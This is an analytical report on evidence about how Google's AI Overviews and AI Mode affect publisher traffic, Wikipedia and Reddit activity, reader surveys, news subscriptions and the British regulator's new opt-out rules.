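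Seer advises clients to seek citations in AI Overviews because cited brands get 120% more clicks per impression than uncited ones. But a single account, with a click-through rate of only 0.2%, supplied 47% of the uncited group's impressions. Without it, the uncited group's average rises from 0.94% to 1.61%, and the advantage of a citation shrinks to about 29%. Well-known brands probably get cited more easily and also attract more clicks, so even 29% may overstate the effect of a citation.

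### Would those people have clicked anyway?

Google chooses where to show an overview, and this weakens all of these comparisons. It tends to choose questions that a short answer can settle, and people who ask such questions often don't click on anything.

The click rates in the Pew study, 8% for searches with an overview and 15% for those without, could occur even if overviews had no effect on anyone. Suppose there are only two kinds of search, and that people click a result in 5% of searches for a quick fact, such as the number of ounces in a pound, and 20% of searches for something longer, such as advice on buying a house. If Google shows overviews on 80 quick-fact searches and 20 longer ones, people click 8 times in 100 searches, or 8%. If another 100 quick-fact searches and 200 longer ones have no overview, people click 45 times in 300 searches, or 15%.

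Chapekis and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing searches of similar length and form and allowing for some people clicking more than others. Pages with an overview still had fewer clicks, but the gap varied with the kind of search. In their model, the odds of a click on a two-word search that isn't a question are 47% lower when an overview appears. For a ten-word question containing a noun and a verb, the odds are only about 21% lower, although the estimated effect of question form is less certain than that of length. Overviews were most common on long questions, where the gap was smaller.

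These controls don't account for whether someone needed to visit a website. "How tall is the Eiffel Tower" and "How safe is the Boeing 737" are both six-word questions, but the first can be answered with just a number. The study acknowledges that its data can't establish cause.

Scrunch found that people clicked through to a publisher on about 20% of news searches with an overview and 30% of those without. It also has the clearest evidence that this gap partly reflects which searches get overviews. When Scrunch compared the same query with and without an overview, the gap shrank to about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Weather and sports searches help explain why. Google showed overviews on 59% of weather searches, and only 13% of weather searches without an overview led to a publisher. It showed overviews on 5% of searches for sports results, and 53% of those without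 an overview led to a publisher.

Overviews may still hurt news publishers. Google might add an overview to a query only once a story has settled down, when readers are looking for something different, so comparing clicks on the same query with and without an overview may not be fair. Scrunch also sells software for improving AI visibility, so it benefits if publishers worry less about clicks and more about how they appear in answers. One experiment avoided the comparison problem by hiding overviews from randomly chosen people, and it found that overviews reduce clicks.

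Law cites other firms' estimates as confirmation of his own, and several are close to 50%. Sistrix put the click-through rate for the first result at 27% without an overview and 11% with one. *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* (Brooker, 2025) reported that Authoritas, a search software company, found losses of 47.5% on desktop and 37.7% on mobile for British news keywords. Those figures were part of a legal complaint to Britain's competition regulator. If each firm is comparing different kinds of query, the estimates could all be too high even though they agree.

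### Google's own click reports

Publishers can now check some of this against Google's records. In June 2026, Google announced Search Console reports that counted only impressions in AI features (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). It began adding clicks on December 1, 2026 (Schwartz, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, 2026).

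Google says that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, didn't find this on most of the sites he checked. AI impressions rose on all of them between the two periods he compared, while click-through rates fell on most. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, separately checked ten sites and found that the click-through rate in AI features was less than half that of web search. Neither check contradicts Google, because the other half of sites could have lower rates in AI features, and samples this small could easily come from that half.

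Even a high click rate wouldn't prove that AI features bring publishers more readers. If Google shows a publisher's link in 1,000 overviews and 40 people click, the publisher can count those 40 visits but can't tell whether the same searches would have brought 60 without the overviews.

The new data is also hard for news sites to interpret. Some overviews contain a Top Stories box, the row of headlines Google has long shown for news searches, and Google's help pages don't say whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. A newspaper with a high AI click-through rate may just be getting its usual Top Stories readers from a different part of the page.

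## Experiments and rollout studies that isolate the effect of AI answers

A fair test of AI Overviews requires two groups of people who search in the same way, only one of which sees the overviews. Google could run that test on millions of users, but two academics without access to its systems built a browser extension to run their own.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and recorded up to two weeks of each person's browsing in January and February 2026. A Chrome extension randomly assigned people to three groups. It changed nothing for 396 of them. For 374, it removed every AI Overview as the results page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

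Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered the outcomes and subgroups they planned to examine in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* before they began recruiting, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards. They recruited fewer than the roughly 1,500 participants they had hoped for, so the subgroup results are based on fewer people than planned.

### Clicks with the overviews hidden

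The April draft reported a 38% loss of organic clicks, and the June revision, which PPC Land describes, reported 39.8%. In the revision, 41% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people made an average of 0.62 organic clicks when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 when they saw it. The share of searches that ended without a click to an outside site was 54% with the overview hidden and 73% with it showing, a relative increase of 34.5%.

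The other searches provide a check. The extension had nothing to remove from them, so the two groups should have clicked about equally often, and they did. In the April draft, people with normal Google averaged 0.63 clicks and people with overviews hidden averaged 0.66.

Google may put overviews on searches where people wouldn't have clicked anyway, which is a problem for comparisons like the Pew panel study. These figures also help address that problem. In the April draft, searches that would have had an overview drew 0.61 clicks when it was hidden, nearly as many as the 0.66 on other searches. So at least in this sample, people would otherwise have made most of the missing clicks.

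After two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups, so people who had been seeing overviews lost them and the others got them back. About 60% of participants had kept the extension installed. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told Seufert that the results after the swap were consistent with those of the first two weeks.

Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 87% of them. In the April draft, hiding a top overview raised clicks per search from 0.32 to 0.60. Clicks on the first organic result rose the most, from 0.12 to 0.23. Hiding an overview lower down made no difference, but Google chose the positions and may put overviews lower on searches where people are likely to want a website.

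The loss was also concentrated in informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. The researchers found no detectable effect on searches for a particular site or for something to buy, but they had far fewer of these to study. This is mildly reassuring for a newspaper whose readers search for it by name.

The extension removed the answer and moved the links back up at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. If clicks fell mostly because the overview pushes links down, Google could restore many of them by shrinking the overview or making people open it, both of which Agarwal suggested to Seufert. If they fell mostly because the overview answers the question, shrinking it would help less.

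The 39.8% may also be a little higher than what publishers would get back if Google dropped AI Overviews altogether. Google might put one of its older answer boxes in the same place, and some people would stop there.

In the April draft, hiding overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search for people over 37 and 0.18 for younger people. It added 0.28 for people comfortable using AI tools and 0.15 for the rest. If the difference by comfort with AI is real, the loss of clicks could grow as more people get used to AI. Sen also raised the opposite possibility, that people will learn to scroll past overviews as they get used to them.

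### More searches, better visits, happier users

Google has argued that AI answers lead people to search more. Over the two weeks, people with normal Google made about 98 searches each, and those without overviews made about 5 fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so the experiment doesn't rule out a sizable increase in searching. But total clicks per person take any extra searching into account. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made about 16 organic clicks each, compared with between 23 and 24 for people who didn't.

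Google also argues that the remaining visits are better ones. Agarwal and Sen measured how often people pressed the back button to return to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. They found no difference between the groups on any of these measures.

If overviews mainly removed worthless visits, the two groups' visits should have differed. For example, if 20% of ordinary visits lasted under ten seconds but 40% of the visits that overviews removed did, the share of such short visits would have been about 28% in the group without overviews and 20% in the group with them. However, the experiment couldn't track whether people went on to buy or subscribe, and links inside the overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks, too few to judge separately. Google could still be right that people who click those links are unusually valuable.

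Ad clicks didn't change either, at about 2 per 100 affected searches in both groups. With so few clicks, even a fairly large change could have gone undetected. Still, the experiment gives Google no obvious advertising reason to remove overviews.

Users didn't seem to miss the AI answers. Both groups rated Google nearly identically on overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, at around 4 out of 5. More than 95% of people in each group said they hadn't noticed a change in their search results or weren't sure.

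Agarwal cautioned that people answered the survey only after two weeks, when they may have forgotten small conveniences. An overview that saves someone twenty seconds is useful even if it doesn't change their rating on a five-point scale. The survey makes it hard to argue that overviews greatly improve search, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

### Why the AI Mode result is weaker

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.53 for people with normal Google. The researchers counted a conversation and all its follow-up questions as one search, so clicks per question would be lower.

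But many people left this group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed another one that forced Google to show a plain list of links. Those who most wanted to visit websites had the best reason to leave, so the people who stayed may already have been less likely to click. This is why Agarwal and Sen call the result exploratory. Those who stayed also rated search more than a point lower for satisfaction and quality, which at least shows that the survey could detect strong dislike.

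The experiment also forced people into AI Mode for every search, including searches for their bank's homepage, which is harsher than letting them choose it. On the other hand, Google rebuilt search around AI Mode three months after the experiment ended, so the normal group used a search page that Google has since changed. The experiment did not include phones, where an overview can fill most of the screen.

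### Wikipedia before and after the launch

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan couldn't control who saw AI Overviews, so they used the difference in launch dates between regions. Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but didn't reach the European Union until 2025. If Overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia, the English edition should have lost more search visits than the German and French ones.

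The Wikimedia Foundation publishes monthly counts of search engine visits to each Wikipedia article. The researchers matched 499,927 English articles with German articles on the same subjects, and 530,873 with French ones. They compared December 2023 through April 2024 with May through December 2024.

This method is called difference-in-differences. In the German comparison, monthly search visits to the average English article fell 15.7%, from 4,222 to 3,559, while visits to the average German article fell 10.8%, from 624 to 557. If the English articles had fallen only as much as the German ones, they would have had about 3,764 visits a month. The actual figure was 5.45% lower, which is the estimated effect of the launch. The French comparison gives an estimate of 4.82%. Together, the two estimates imply about 100 million fewer search visits to English Wikipedia each month.

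Using the same articles in each language rules out some explanations, such as a general loss of interest in chemistry, but not others. The method assumes that without AI Overviews, English and German search visits would have changed by the same percentage, an assumption statisticians call parallel trends.

Because nobody can observe what would have happened without overviews, the researchers checked for problems in the data from before the launch. They found no steady drift between the languages, and no effect when they pretended that overviews had launched in March. But the monthly figures did fluctuate. The estimated loss remains distinguishable from zero as long as the monthly drift after the launch was no more than 40% as large as the biggest one before it for German, or 35% for French. That is a fairly small allowance, although the researchers consider the result robust because the drift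 could build up over eight months.

The data also starts five months before the launch, so there is no earlier summer to show seasonal differences, such as those caused by American and German students taking their holidays at different times. Germany hosted the men's European soccer championship that June and July, and Paris hosted the Olympics soon afterwards. These events may have kept German and French visits up and made the English decline look worse. The American presidential election would have raised English visits in the fall and made the decline look smaller.

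A third comparison shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of language. Measured against Japanese articles through July 2024, English visits fell by 16.5%, about three times as much. The Japanese edition's search visits rose slightly over that period. The researchers treat this result as evidence of the effect's direction but not its size, which seems right.

### From 40% to 5%

Losses of 39.8% and 5% can both be true because they have different denominators. The 39.8% figure covers only searches with an overview, while the 5% figure covers every search visit to English Wikipedia, including visits from countries that didn't have overviews yet and from other search engines.

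Converting the experiment's result to all searches takes one multiplication:

share of searches with an overview × share of clicks lost = 41% × 39.8% ≈ 16%

This assumes that searches without an overview draw about as many clicks as the other searches would if their overviews were removed, and the April draft suggests that they do. Two rougher checks using the draft give 19% and 13%. The first compares clicks across all searches, 0.52 for people with normal Google and 0.64 for people without overviews, but part of that gap comes from searches where the extension changed nothing. The second uses clicks per person and counts only the change on affected searches. So 16% is a reasonable middle figure for these users in early 2026.

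The share of clicks a news publisher loses depends mostly on how often its readers' searches produce an overview. If 15% of searches do, as Define Media Group measured for news, the publisher would lose about 6% of clicks. If more than 40% do, as in Scrunch's panel in June, it would lose at least 16%. Both estimates assume that people searching for news react to an overview as other searchers do, but Scrunch's comparison of identical news queries suggests that they may react less. Both losses are much smaller than the 40% annual fall in Google referrals that Chartbeat recorded.

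Wikipedia takes more steps. The table gives a value for each one, and multiplying them together produces a loss of 5.0%.

| Step | Value | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of English Wikipedia's traffic that comes from the United States | 40% | Americans arrive from search as often as other readers, and only Americans saw overviews |
| Share of those search visits that come from Google | 90% | Google's worldwide market share holds for Americans visiting Wikipedia |
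| Share of those visits that would have met an overview | 35% | Chosen to make the result fit, since nobody measured it |
| Share of clicks lost when an overview appears | 39.8% | Wikipedia in 2024 lost as much as the average site did in 2026 |

The third value in the table, the share of searches that show an overview, would have to be 34% to match the French comparison exactly and 38% to match the German one. Those rates are plausible, because people often go to Wikipedia for the kind of facts that Google often summarizes. But Pew found overviews on only 18% of all searches as late as March 2025. At that rate, the predicted loss would be 2.6%, about half of what the Wikipedia study found.

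The first row is wrong for part of the period. On August 15, 2024, Google brought overviews to Britain, India and four other countries, so many more readers of English Wikipedia saw them in the last four and a half months of the study. If half of the readers had been exposed on average, overviews would have had to appear for only about 28% of their visits to produce a 5% loss.

The last row could be too high or too low. Wikipedia often ranks near the top of the page, where the experiment found the biggest loss, but it is also among the sources overviews cite most, and some people click those links. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also note that the experiment's volunteers were relatively active and knowledgeable users, who may not behave like the general public.

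The two studies are therefore compatible, but neither confirms the other's exact figure, because slightly different values in the table could just as easily have produced 3% or 8%. The multiplication does cast doubt on the Japanese comparison. Even if every American who came from Google had seen an overview, the predicted loss would be about 14%, so something else probably contributed to the 16.5%.

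### Reddit's gain

Reddit seems to have benefited from AI Overviews, at least for a while. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) compared 70,683 general Reddit communities with 34,329 adult ones before and after AI Overviews expanded on August 15, 2024. Google lists both kinds in its ordinary results but lets overviews cite only the general ones.

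Relative to the adult communities, the general ones gained 12.0% more comments a day and 12.4% more people commenting. Because the two figures are so close, the growth must have come mainly from new commenters rather than from regulars writing more. Small and medium-sized communities had the largest percentage gains, which fits the idea that overviews help people find communities they wouldn't otherwise have found.

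Some of this gain may not be real. Comments in the average general community rose from about 105 a day to 115, while in the average adult community they fell from 32 to 29. More than a quarter of the estimated effect comes from that fall, so anything else that reduced comments in adult communities would inflate the result. Google had also signed a licensing deal with Reddit earlier in 2024. The researchers found no jump in comments around the deal, but they looked only at the 30 days on either side, so they could have missed a gradual rise in Reddit's search rankings.

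Comment counts also don't measure visits, so a community could lose thousands of people who wanted a quick answer and still get more comments from the people who wanted a discussion.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing facts from experiences. A summary can tell someone the capital of France, but someone who wants to know what it's like to live in Paris may prefer to read the whole discussion. They had a language model sort the communities into these two types. Those built around advice, opinions and personal experience gained about 17.6 comments a day, compared with 7.7 for those built around facts. They count news as factual, so newspapers are unlikely to gain much from this effect, except perhaps in their advice columns and reader forums.

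After Google released AI Mode, its conversational search tool, worldwide in August 2025, the estimated gain fell from about 17 comments a day to fewer than 5 in the advice and opinion communities, and from 7.7 to 4.8 in the factual communities. AI Mode is a convincing explanation because it lets people ask the follow-up questions that used to send them to Reddit, and because the effect had been steady from April through July before dropping after the launch. However, the data ends in December 2025, and anything else that changed for Reddit that August could have produced the same drop.

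Reddit is also an unusual case because, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out, it doesn't typically rank at the top for many searches but is among the sources that overviews cite most. An overview can therefore lift Reddit from the middle of the page to the top, while it pushes down a publisher that already ranked first.

### What happened with news aggregators

Zhang and colleagues also summarize three of the older studies in which Google News brought publishers readers. Athey and colleagues found that overall news consumption fell by about 20% when the service closed in Spain in December 2014. The effect was smaller in Germany, where outlets had to opt in to extracts from October 2014, and mainly those that did not opt in had a significant loss of visits. Chiou and Tucker studied Google News's temporary removal of stories from the Associated Press, a news agency, and concluded that short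 extracts had been bringing publishers more visits than they took away.

The contrast with the browser experiment is striking. Taking Google News away cost publishers readers, and taking AI Overviews away gave them some back.

### The Washington Post's own AI answers

Publishers can also put AI answers on their own sites, where readers stay with the publisher even if they don't click. The Washington Post tested this in the fall of 2024, before launching a tool called Ask The Post AI. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analyzed the records of 37,561 readers who used the Post's site search between October 1 and November 7. The Post gave 26,639 of them ordinary search results. The other 10,922 also got an AI answer above the results, with links to up to five Post articles.

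As on Google, people opened fewer articles per search when they got an answer. The average fell by 18.9%, from 1.00 to 0.81. But they also searched 29% more often, and the two changes nearly cancel out:

1.294 × 0.811 ≈ 1.05

Each reader opened about 5% more articles in total (margin of error roughly 1% to 9%). They spent 13% longer on the site, much of it on the search pages, and time on article pages rose 6%.

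The Post's readers went straight from a search to an article 53% of the time with ordinary results and 46% of the time with an AI answer. Nearly a third of the clicks from searches with an AI answer went to an article the answer had cited. In the Google experiment, links inside overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks. The comparison isn't exact, because the Post's readers had already chosen the Post, but it suggests that people will use citations when they trust the source and can see the link.

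More searching could mean that the first answer made people curious, or that it didn't answer their question. About 21% of searches ended the visit in both groups, so the answers didn't make people more likely to leave.

Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI answers narrow what people read. They found that readers took in a wider range of topics and also had more topics in common with one another. The paper's largest figure is an 82% rise in information consumed per reader, but it counts one displayed answer as equal to one opened article. Counted in words, the rise was 14%, and nobody knows how many of those words people read.

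The randomization is also hard to verify. The Post reported that it assigned readers independently of their characteristics, but it didn't share the code or the intended proportions, and the share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day. The groups differed slightly from the start. For example, 64% of the ordinary group had entered the site through the homepage, compared with 60% of the AI group. Differences this small can't explain a 29% increase in searching, but they might account for some of the 5% increase in articles opened, an outcome the researchers' adjusted estimates don't include.

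The gain in reading is small for a publisher considering such a tool. The AI group opened about 945 more articles than it would have at the ordinary group's rate, and the Post generated 14,413 answers, about 15 for each extra article. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan assume that a page view earns a publisher between 0.9 and 3.1 cents in advertising. Even at the higher figure, each answer would bring in about a fifth of a cent from extra article views, before the cost of generating it. Ads on the search pages, where readers spent 58% more time, could add to this.

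The tool also wouldn't replace visitors lost to Google, because it serves only people who have already reached the site. Its links all lead to other Post articles, whereas a follow-up question on Google gives Google the extra search and may produce an answer that cites a competitor. That should help most with subscribers, who have paid for the whole archive and may value a better way to search it. The experiment didn't measure whether the tool made them more likely to renew.

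## What publishers expect and what readers say they do

The Washington Post tested its AI answers on people who had already come to its site, but most plans for Google Zero depend on many more readers coming directly and a good number of them paying. Surveys are the main evidence on whether readers will do either. Surveys of executives also show how much lost traffic publishers think they must replace.

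### What executives expect to lose

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford, surveys news executives every year. For the 2026 edition, *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*, Nic Newman asked 280 digital leaders in 51 countries and territories how they expected search traffic to change over the next three years. On average they expected it to fall by 43%, and about a fifth expected to lose more than 75%.

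If the most pessimistic fifth of publishers expected to lose an average of 80% of their search traffic, the others must have expected to lose about 34% on average. Most were therefore not planning for search traffic to fall close to zero.

In results Newman published in January 2026, executives expected search traffic to fall 43% over three years, or about 17% a year. That already looks too slow. If total pageviews held steady, Chartbeat's North American figures imply that search traffic fell 25% in the nine months after the last quarter of 2025. It would have to fall only a further 24% from there by the end of 2028 to reach the executives' figure. They could still be right, because the decline slowed during 2026.

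Newman also asked executives where they would put more or less effort. He reported net scores, the percentage who planned to do more minus the percentage who planned to do less. Original investigations and on-the-ground reporting scored +91, and analysis and explanation scored +82. Service journalism, or practical advice such as how to renew a passport, scored −42, and general news scored −38. These choices fit the evidence on clicks, since an AI Overview can easily replace a page of practical advice.

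But a score of +91 means almost everyone has the same plan. Investigations are expensive, and a publisher that does more of them won't stand out if its competitors also do more. An executive who plans to hire one reporter also adds as much to the score as one who plans to hire twenty.

For distribution, YouTube scored +74 and AI platforms such as ChatGPT +61, while traditional Google search scored −25. About three-quarters of the executives named subscriptions and memberships as an important source of revenue for the year ahead, and fewer named advertising.

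### How good were their earlier expectations?

For an earlier edition, *Trends and Predictions 2025*, Newman and Cherubini (2025) surveyed 326 news leaders in 51 countries and found that 74% were worried about losing search traffic as search engines added AI Overviews. That worry can be partly checked against Chartbeat data, which show that Google search referrals to the publishers it tracks fell by a third in the year to November 2025.

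The worried majority were right that search traffic would fall. But an executive who expected to lose 5% of it and one who expected to lose half could both say they were worried, so the answers don't show how well executives estimate the size of a loss. The 43% forecast is more useful because it has a number and a deadline, but nobody can fully check it until the end of 2028.

Executives also read the same trade publications and attend the same conferences, so their answers aren't independent, and a widely reported traffic figure can change hundreds of them at once. The Reuters Institute doesn't choose its respondents at random either, and they are unlikely to include a small site with no digital strategy chief. The forecast is best read as a record of what large publishers were budgeting for in early 2026.

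### What readers say about AI answers

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* has the most detailed survey of how the public uses AI answers in search. The polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States) between June 5 and July 15, 2025. Of those surveyed, 54% said they had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the previous week, with 61% saying so in the United States and 64% in Britain.

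In France it was 29%, even though Google had not yet launched AI Overviews there. Some of these people may have used another search engine or had a chatbot in mind, and others may have mistaken one of Google's older answer boxes for AI. The French result suggests that the figures for other countries also include a fair number of mistakes.

Half of those who had seen AI answers, or about 27% of everyone surveyed, said they trusted them. They liked the speed and how an answer draws on a lot of information at once. Many said they check answers about health and politics against other sources. If they do, publishers that cover those subjects should keep more of their visitors, but people may check less often than they say.

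The Institute also asked people who had seen AI answers how often they click the links in them. About 33% said always or often, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Younger people were more likely to say they click.

These answers are very hard to reconcile with what people do. If the 33% who say they click "always or often" did so on only one in five of the overviews they see, and nobody else ever clicked, there would still be between 6 and 7 clicks for every 100 overviews. Pew's browsing records from March 2025 show about 1. The two studies cover different countries and months, and Pew's figure gives more weight to people who search a lot, who may click less. But those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

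People may be describing what they think a careful reader does, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. They may also be remembering clicks on the ordinary results below the overview. The Reuters Institute itself warns that reported and actual behavior may differ. The answers are more useful for comparing groups than for estimating traffic, as long as the groups exaggerate by about the same amount.

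### Chatbots as a source of news

In the same 2025 survey, 24% of people had used generative AI in the past week to get information, but only 6% had used it to get news, up from 3% a year earlier. The share using it for news was 8% among people aged 18 to 24 and 5% among those 55 and over. The Institute's separate *Digital News Report 2025*, which covered 48 countries and territories, found a similar 7%.

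Among people who used AI for news, 54% had asked it for the latest news, the most common use. Many also wanted help with a story they had already found. Of the 18- to 24-year-olds in this group, 48% had used AI to make a story easier to understand, compared with 27% of those 55 and over. A reader who pastes in an article and asks for an explanation may already have visited the publisher's site, so this use hurts publishers less than asking for the latest news does.

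Use has since grown quickly. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six countries. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% across the nine had used generative AI for information in the past week. The change of countries can't explain much of the rise from 24%. If use had stayed at 24% in the original six, the three new countries would have had to average 66% to bring the overall figure to 38%.

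"Information" covers recipes and homework as well as news, so publishers can't treat all of that growth as lost readers. But people don't always define news the way a newsroom would. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a new tax applies to them may not count the answer as news, though a newspaper would once have supplied it.

For its 2026 *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries and territories how often they click through to news sources from different places. The results accompany its June 2026 chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*. Only 4% said they always or often click through from AI tools, compared with 19% for search results and 17% for social media. South Korea had the highest figure for AI tools, at 8%.

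PPC Land's *News sites are dying social media and chatbots are eating the audience* presents the 4% as a share of chatbot users, but it is a share of everyone surveyed, including the many people who never get news from a chatbot. If 10 of every 100 people got news from chatbots and 4 of them often clicked through, while 45 got news from search and 19 of them often clicked through, the rates would be 40% and 42%. The survey shows that few people reach publishers through chatbots, which matches the traffic counts, but it doesn't show that a chatbot user is much less likely to click than a search user.

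People said they clicked through from search and social media mostly to learn more about the story, and from AI tools mostly to verify the answer or find out about the publication it cited. Someone checking one fact may leave as soon as they find it, but someone curious about the publication is a promising visitor for a site trying to build a direct audience. Publishers might benefit from giving these visitors more information about the publication.

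### How many readers go direct

The *Digital News Report* also tracks the main way people say they came across news online in the past week. The share who named going directly to a news website or app fell from 32% in 2018 to 22% in 2023. This decline came before AI Overviews, while more people were naming social media as their main route.

The question measures only people's main route to news, so it misses a reader who visits a newspaper's homepage every morning but sees more news on Instagram. It also doesn't measure how much people read. A site could lose a third of its direct visitors and keep most of its direct pageviews if the people who left were the ones who read the least.

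Distrust of AI might help publishers win back direct readers. In the 2025 AI survey, 62% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by humans and only 12% with news made entirely by AI. Abu-Fadel reports that comfort with news made entirely by AI was still 12% in 2026. This somewhat supports VandeHei's bet at Axios that people will want reporting that humans have checked.

But being comfortable with human journalism doesn't require readers to do anything, and many may still read an AI summary of it. Only 33% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, so a newspaper can't assume that readers know a human was involved. Publishers' own use of AI could blur the difference further. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 20% of people in the nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week.

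### How many pay

The *Digital News Report* asks whether people have paid for online news, or used a paid online news service, in the past year. That includes digital subscriptions, packages that combine print and digital, and one-off payments for an article or app. The Institute tracks the trend in 20 mostly rich countries where publishers have pushed hard for online payments.

| Survey year | Paid for online news in the past year, 20 countries |
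|---|---|
| 2016 | 12% |
| 2021 | 17% |
| 2022 | 17% |
| 2023 | 17% |
| 2024 | 17% |
| 2025 | 18% |

The share of people who pay for news had almost stopped growing by 2021. For its AI survey, which YouGov runs in a similar way, the Institute advises against treating differences of two percentage points or less as meaningful. By that rule, the share didn't change between 2021 and 2025. The true share may be somewhat lower than the survey found, because online panels attract people who are better educated and more politically active than average, and such people are more likely to buy news.

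Countries also vary widely around the average. In 2025, 42% of people in Norway and 31% in Sweden had paid, compared with 20% in the United States and 10% in Britain. Norway shows that a much larger paying public is possible, but Norwegians were unusually keen newspaper subscribers in the print era, and their publishers face less competition from free news in their own language than American or British publishers do.

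The American share rose from 9% in 2016 to 16% in 2017, around Donald Trump's first election. It has grown only slowly since, and publishers can't plan for another news event like that.

### The same payers

An individual publisher can still grow when the share of people paying for news is flat, because subscribers can switch titles or take out a second subscription. But a flat share makes it hard for many publishers to grow at once.

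Suppose ten publishers have 100,000 subscribers each, and 800,000 people hold those million subscriptions. If nobody has more than two, a quarter of these people have two. Now suppose every publisher wants 20% more subscribers. If the number of people paying doesn't change, half of them must have two. That's possible, and paying for more than one title is already common in the United States. But the *Digital News Report* has found that in most countries a few big national brands take a large share of subscriptions, and a second subscription is easy to cancel when money is tight.

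New-subscriber counts can hide this competition. If 10,000 people cancel The Verge and join Wired while another 10,000 do the reverse, both sites can announce 10,000 new subscribers, though neither has grown. No one can tell whether the market is expanding unless publishers also report cancellations.

Discounts can bring in people who wouldn't pay full price, but each of those subscribers brings in less money. In the 2024 report, 41% of people with a news subscription said they were paying less than the full price. A publisher with 1,000 subscribers at $10 a month that adds 200 at $5 has 20% more subscribers but only 10% more revenue. More than half of those who didn't subscribe said they wouldn't pay anything.

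The survey is a weaker guide to publications that sell to people at work. Axios and Business Insider can ask an employer to pay, and a finance department can buy a specialist newsletter without giving up its employees' newspaper subscriptions. Those publishers have a better chance of growing at the same time, at least while they cover different professions. General news sites launching subscriptions in 2026 will probably have to take many of their customers from one another or from the large newspapers.

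## Opt-outs, payments and court rulings

Publishers that can't count on many new subscribers can also try to get better terms from Google. They want either to opt out of AI Overviews while staying in ordinary search, or to be paid for the articles Google's answers draw on. So far a British regulator has helped them more than American courts have.

### All of Google or none of it

Google's main crawler, Googlebot, fetches pages for both ordinary search results and AI answers. Publishers could always block it, but their links would then disappear from Google search as well. Google also let sites forbid extracts from a page, which kept the text out of AI Overviews but removed the preview under the ordinary link, giving searchers less reason to click. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes blocking Googlebot as once the only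 way to stay out of the AI features. Another setting, Google-Extended, lets a site prevent its pages from being used to train Google's AI models, but it never kept them out of AI Overviews.

In July 2026, Neil Vogel of People Inc. told The Wall Street Journal that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table", Tobitt reports. On an August 4 investor call, he said he wasn't doing it yet. He wanted to keep People Inc.'s articles out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, as he would with any AI company that had no deal with him, but he couldn't do that without also leaving Google's search results. Blocking Google would have risked about a fifth of the traffic to his main brands to gain a stronger position in negotiations.

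Four weeks later, every website could refuse AI Overviews and stay in search. Vogel faced a much harsher choice in August, so his decision then is weak evidence of what People Inc. will do now.

### How the new control works

Sites are included in Google's AI search features by default but can opt out through a setting in Search Console. When a site opts out, Google stops linking to it in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*. Google also stops giving the model the site's pages to base its answers on, a practice called grounding. Most of the site's content drops out of these features within a day or two.

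A publisher can choose different settings for different parts of its site. For example, a newspaper could take example.com/recipes/ out of the AI answers and leave example.com/news/ in. This is useful because a summary can replace some pages much more easily than others.

Opting out doesn't stop Google from training its models on the site, so a publisher that also objects to training has to block Google-Extended as well. Google can also keep using the pages to run ordinary search, for instance to understand the language people use. Google promised in its June announcement, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, not to treat an opt-out as a ranking signal elsewhere in search. Without that promise, many publishers would avoid the setting for fear of hurting their rankings.

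The control took effect first for British sites, on June 17, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*. Some American sites had it by early July, and Google finished extending it to all websites worldwide on August 31, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported.

### What the British regulator required

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had been pressing Google for such a control. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for how a powerful company behaves. The CMA proposed rules on publishers' content in January 2026, and Google announced in March that it was developing an opt-out. The CMA published the final rules in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) on June 3, the same day Google announced its test.

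Google must let publishers withhold their content from its AI answers and from AI training. It must also explain how it uses the content and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately. Most of these rules were due to take effect on December 3, 2026, but Google has until early March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page. Google had argued that page-level control would require constant re-crawling and confuse users. The CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling and noted that Google already offers page-level settings for other purposes.

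The rules also require Google to give publishers figures for impressions, clicks and click-through rates from its AI features, separate from the rest of search. The CMA expects Google to label visits from AI features so that publishers can recognize them in their own records. A publisher could then test Pichai's claim that AI search sends better visitors by checking how many of these visitors subscribe.

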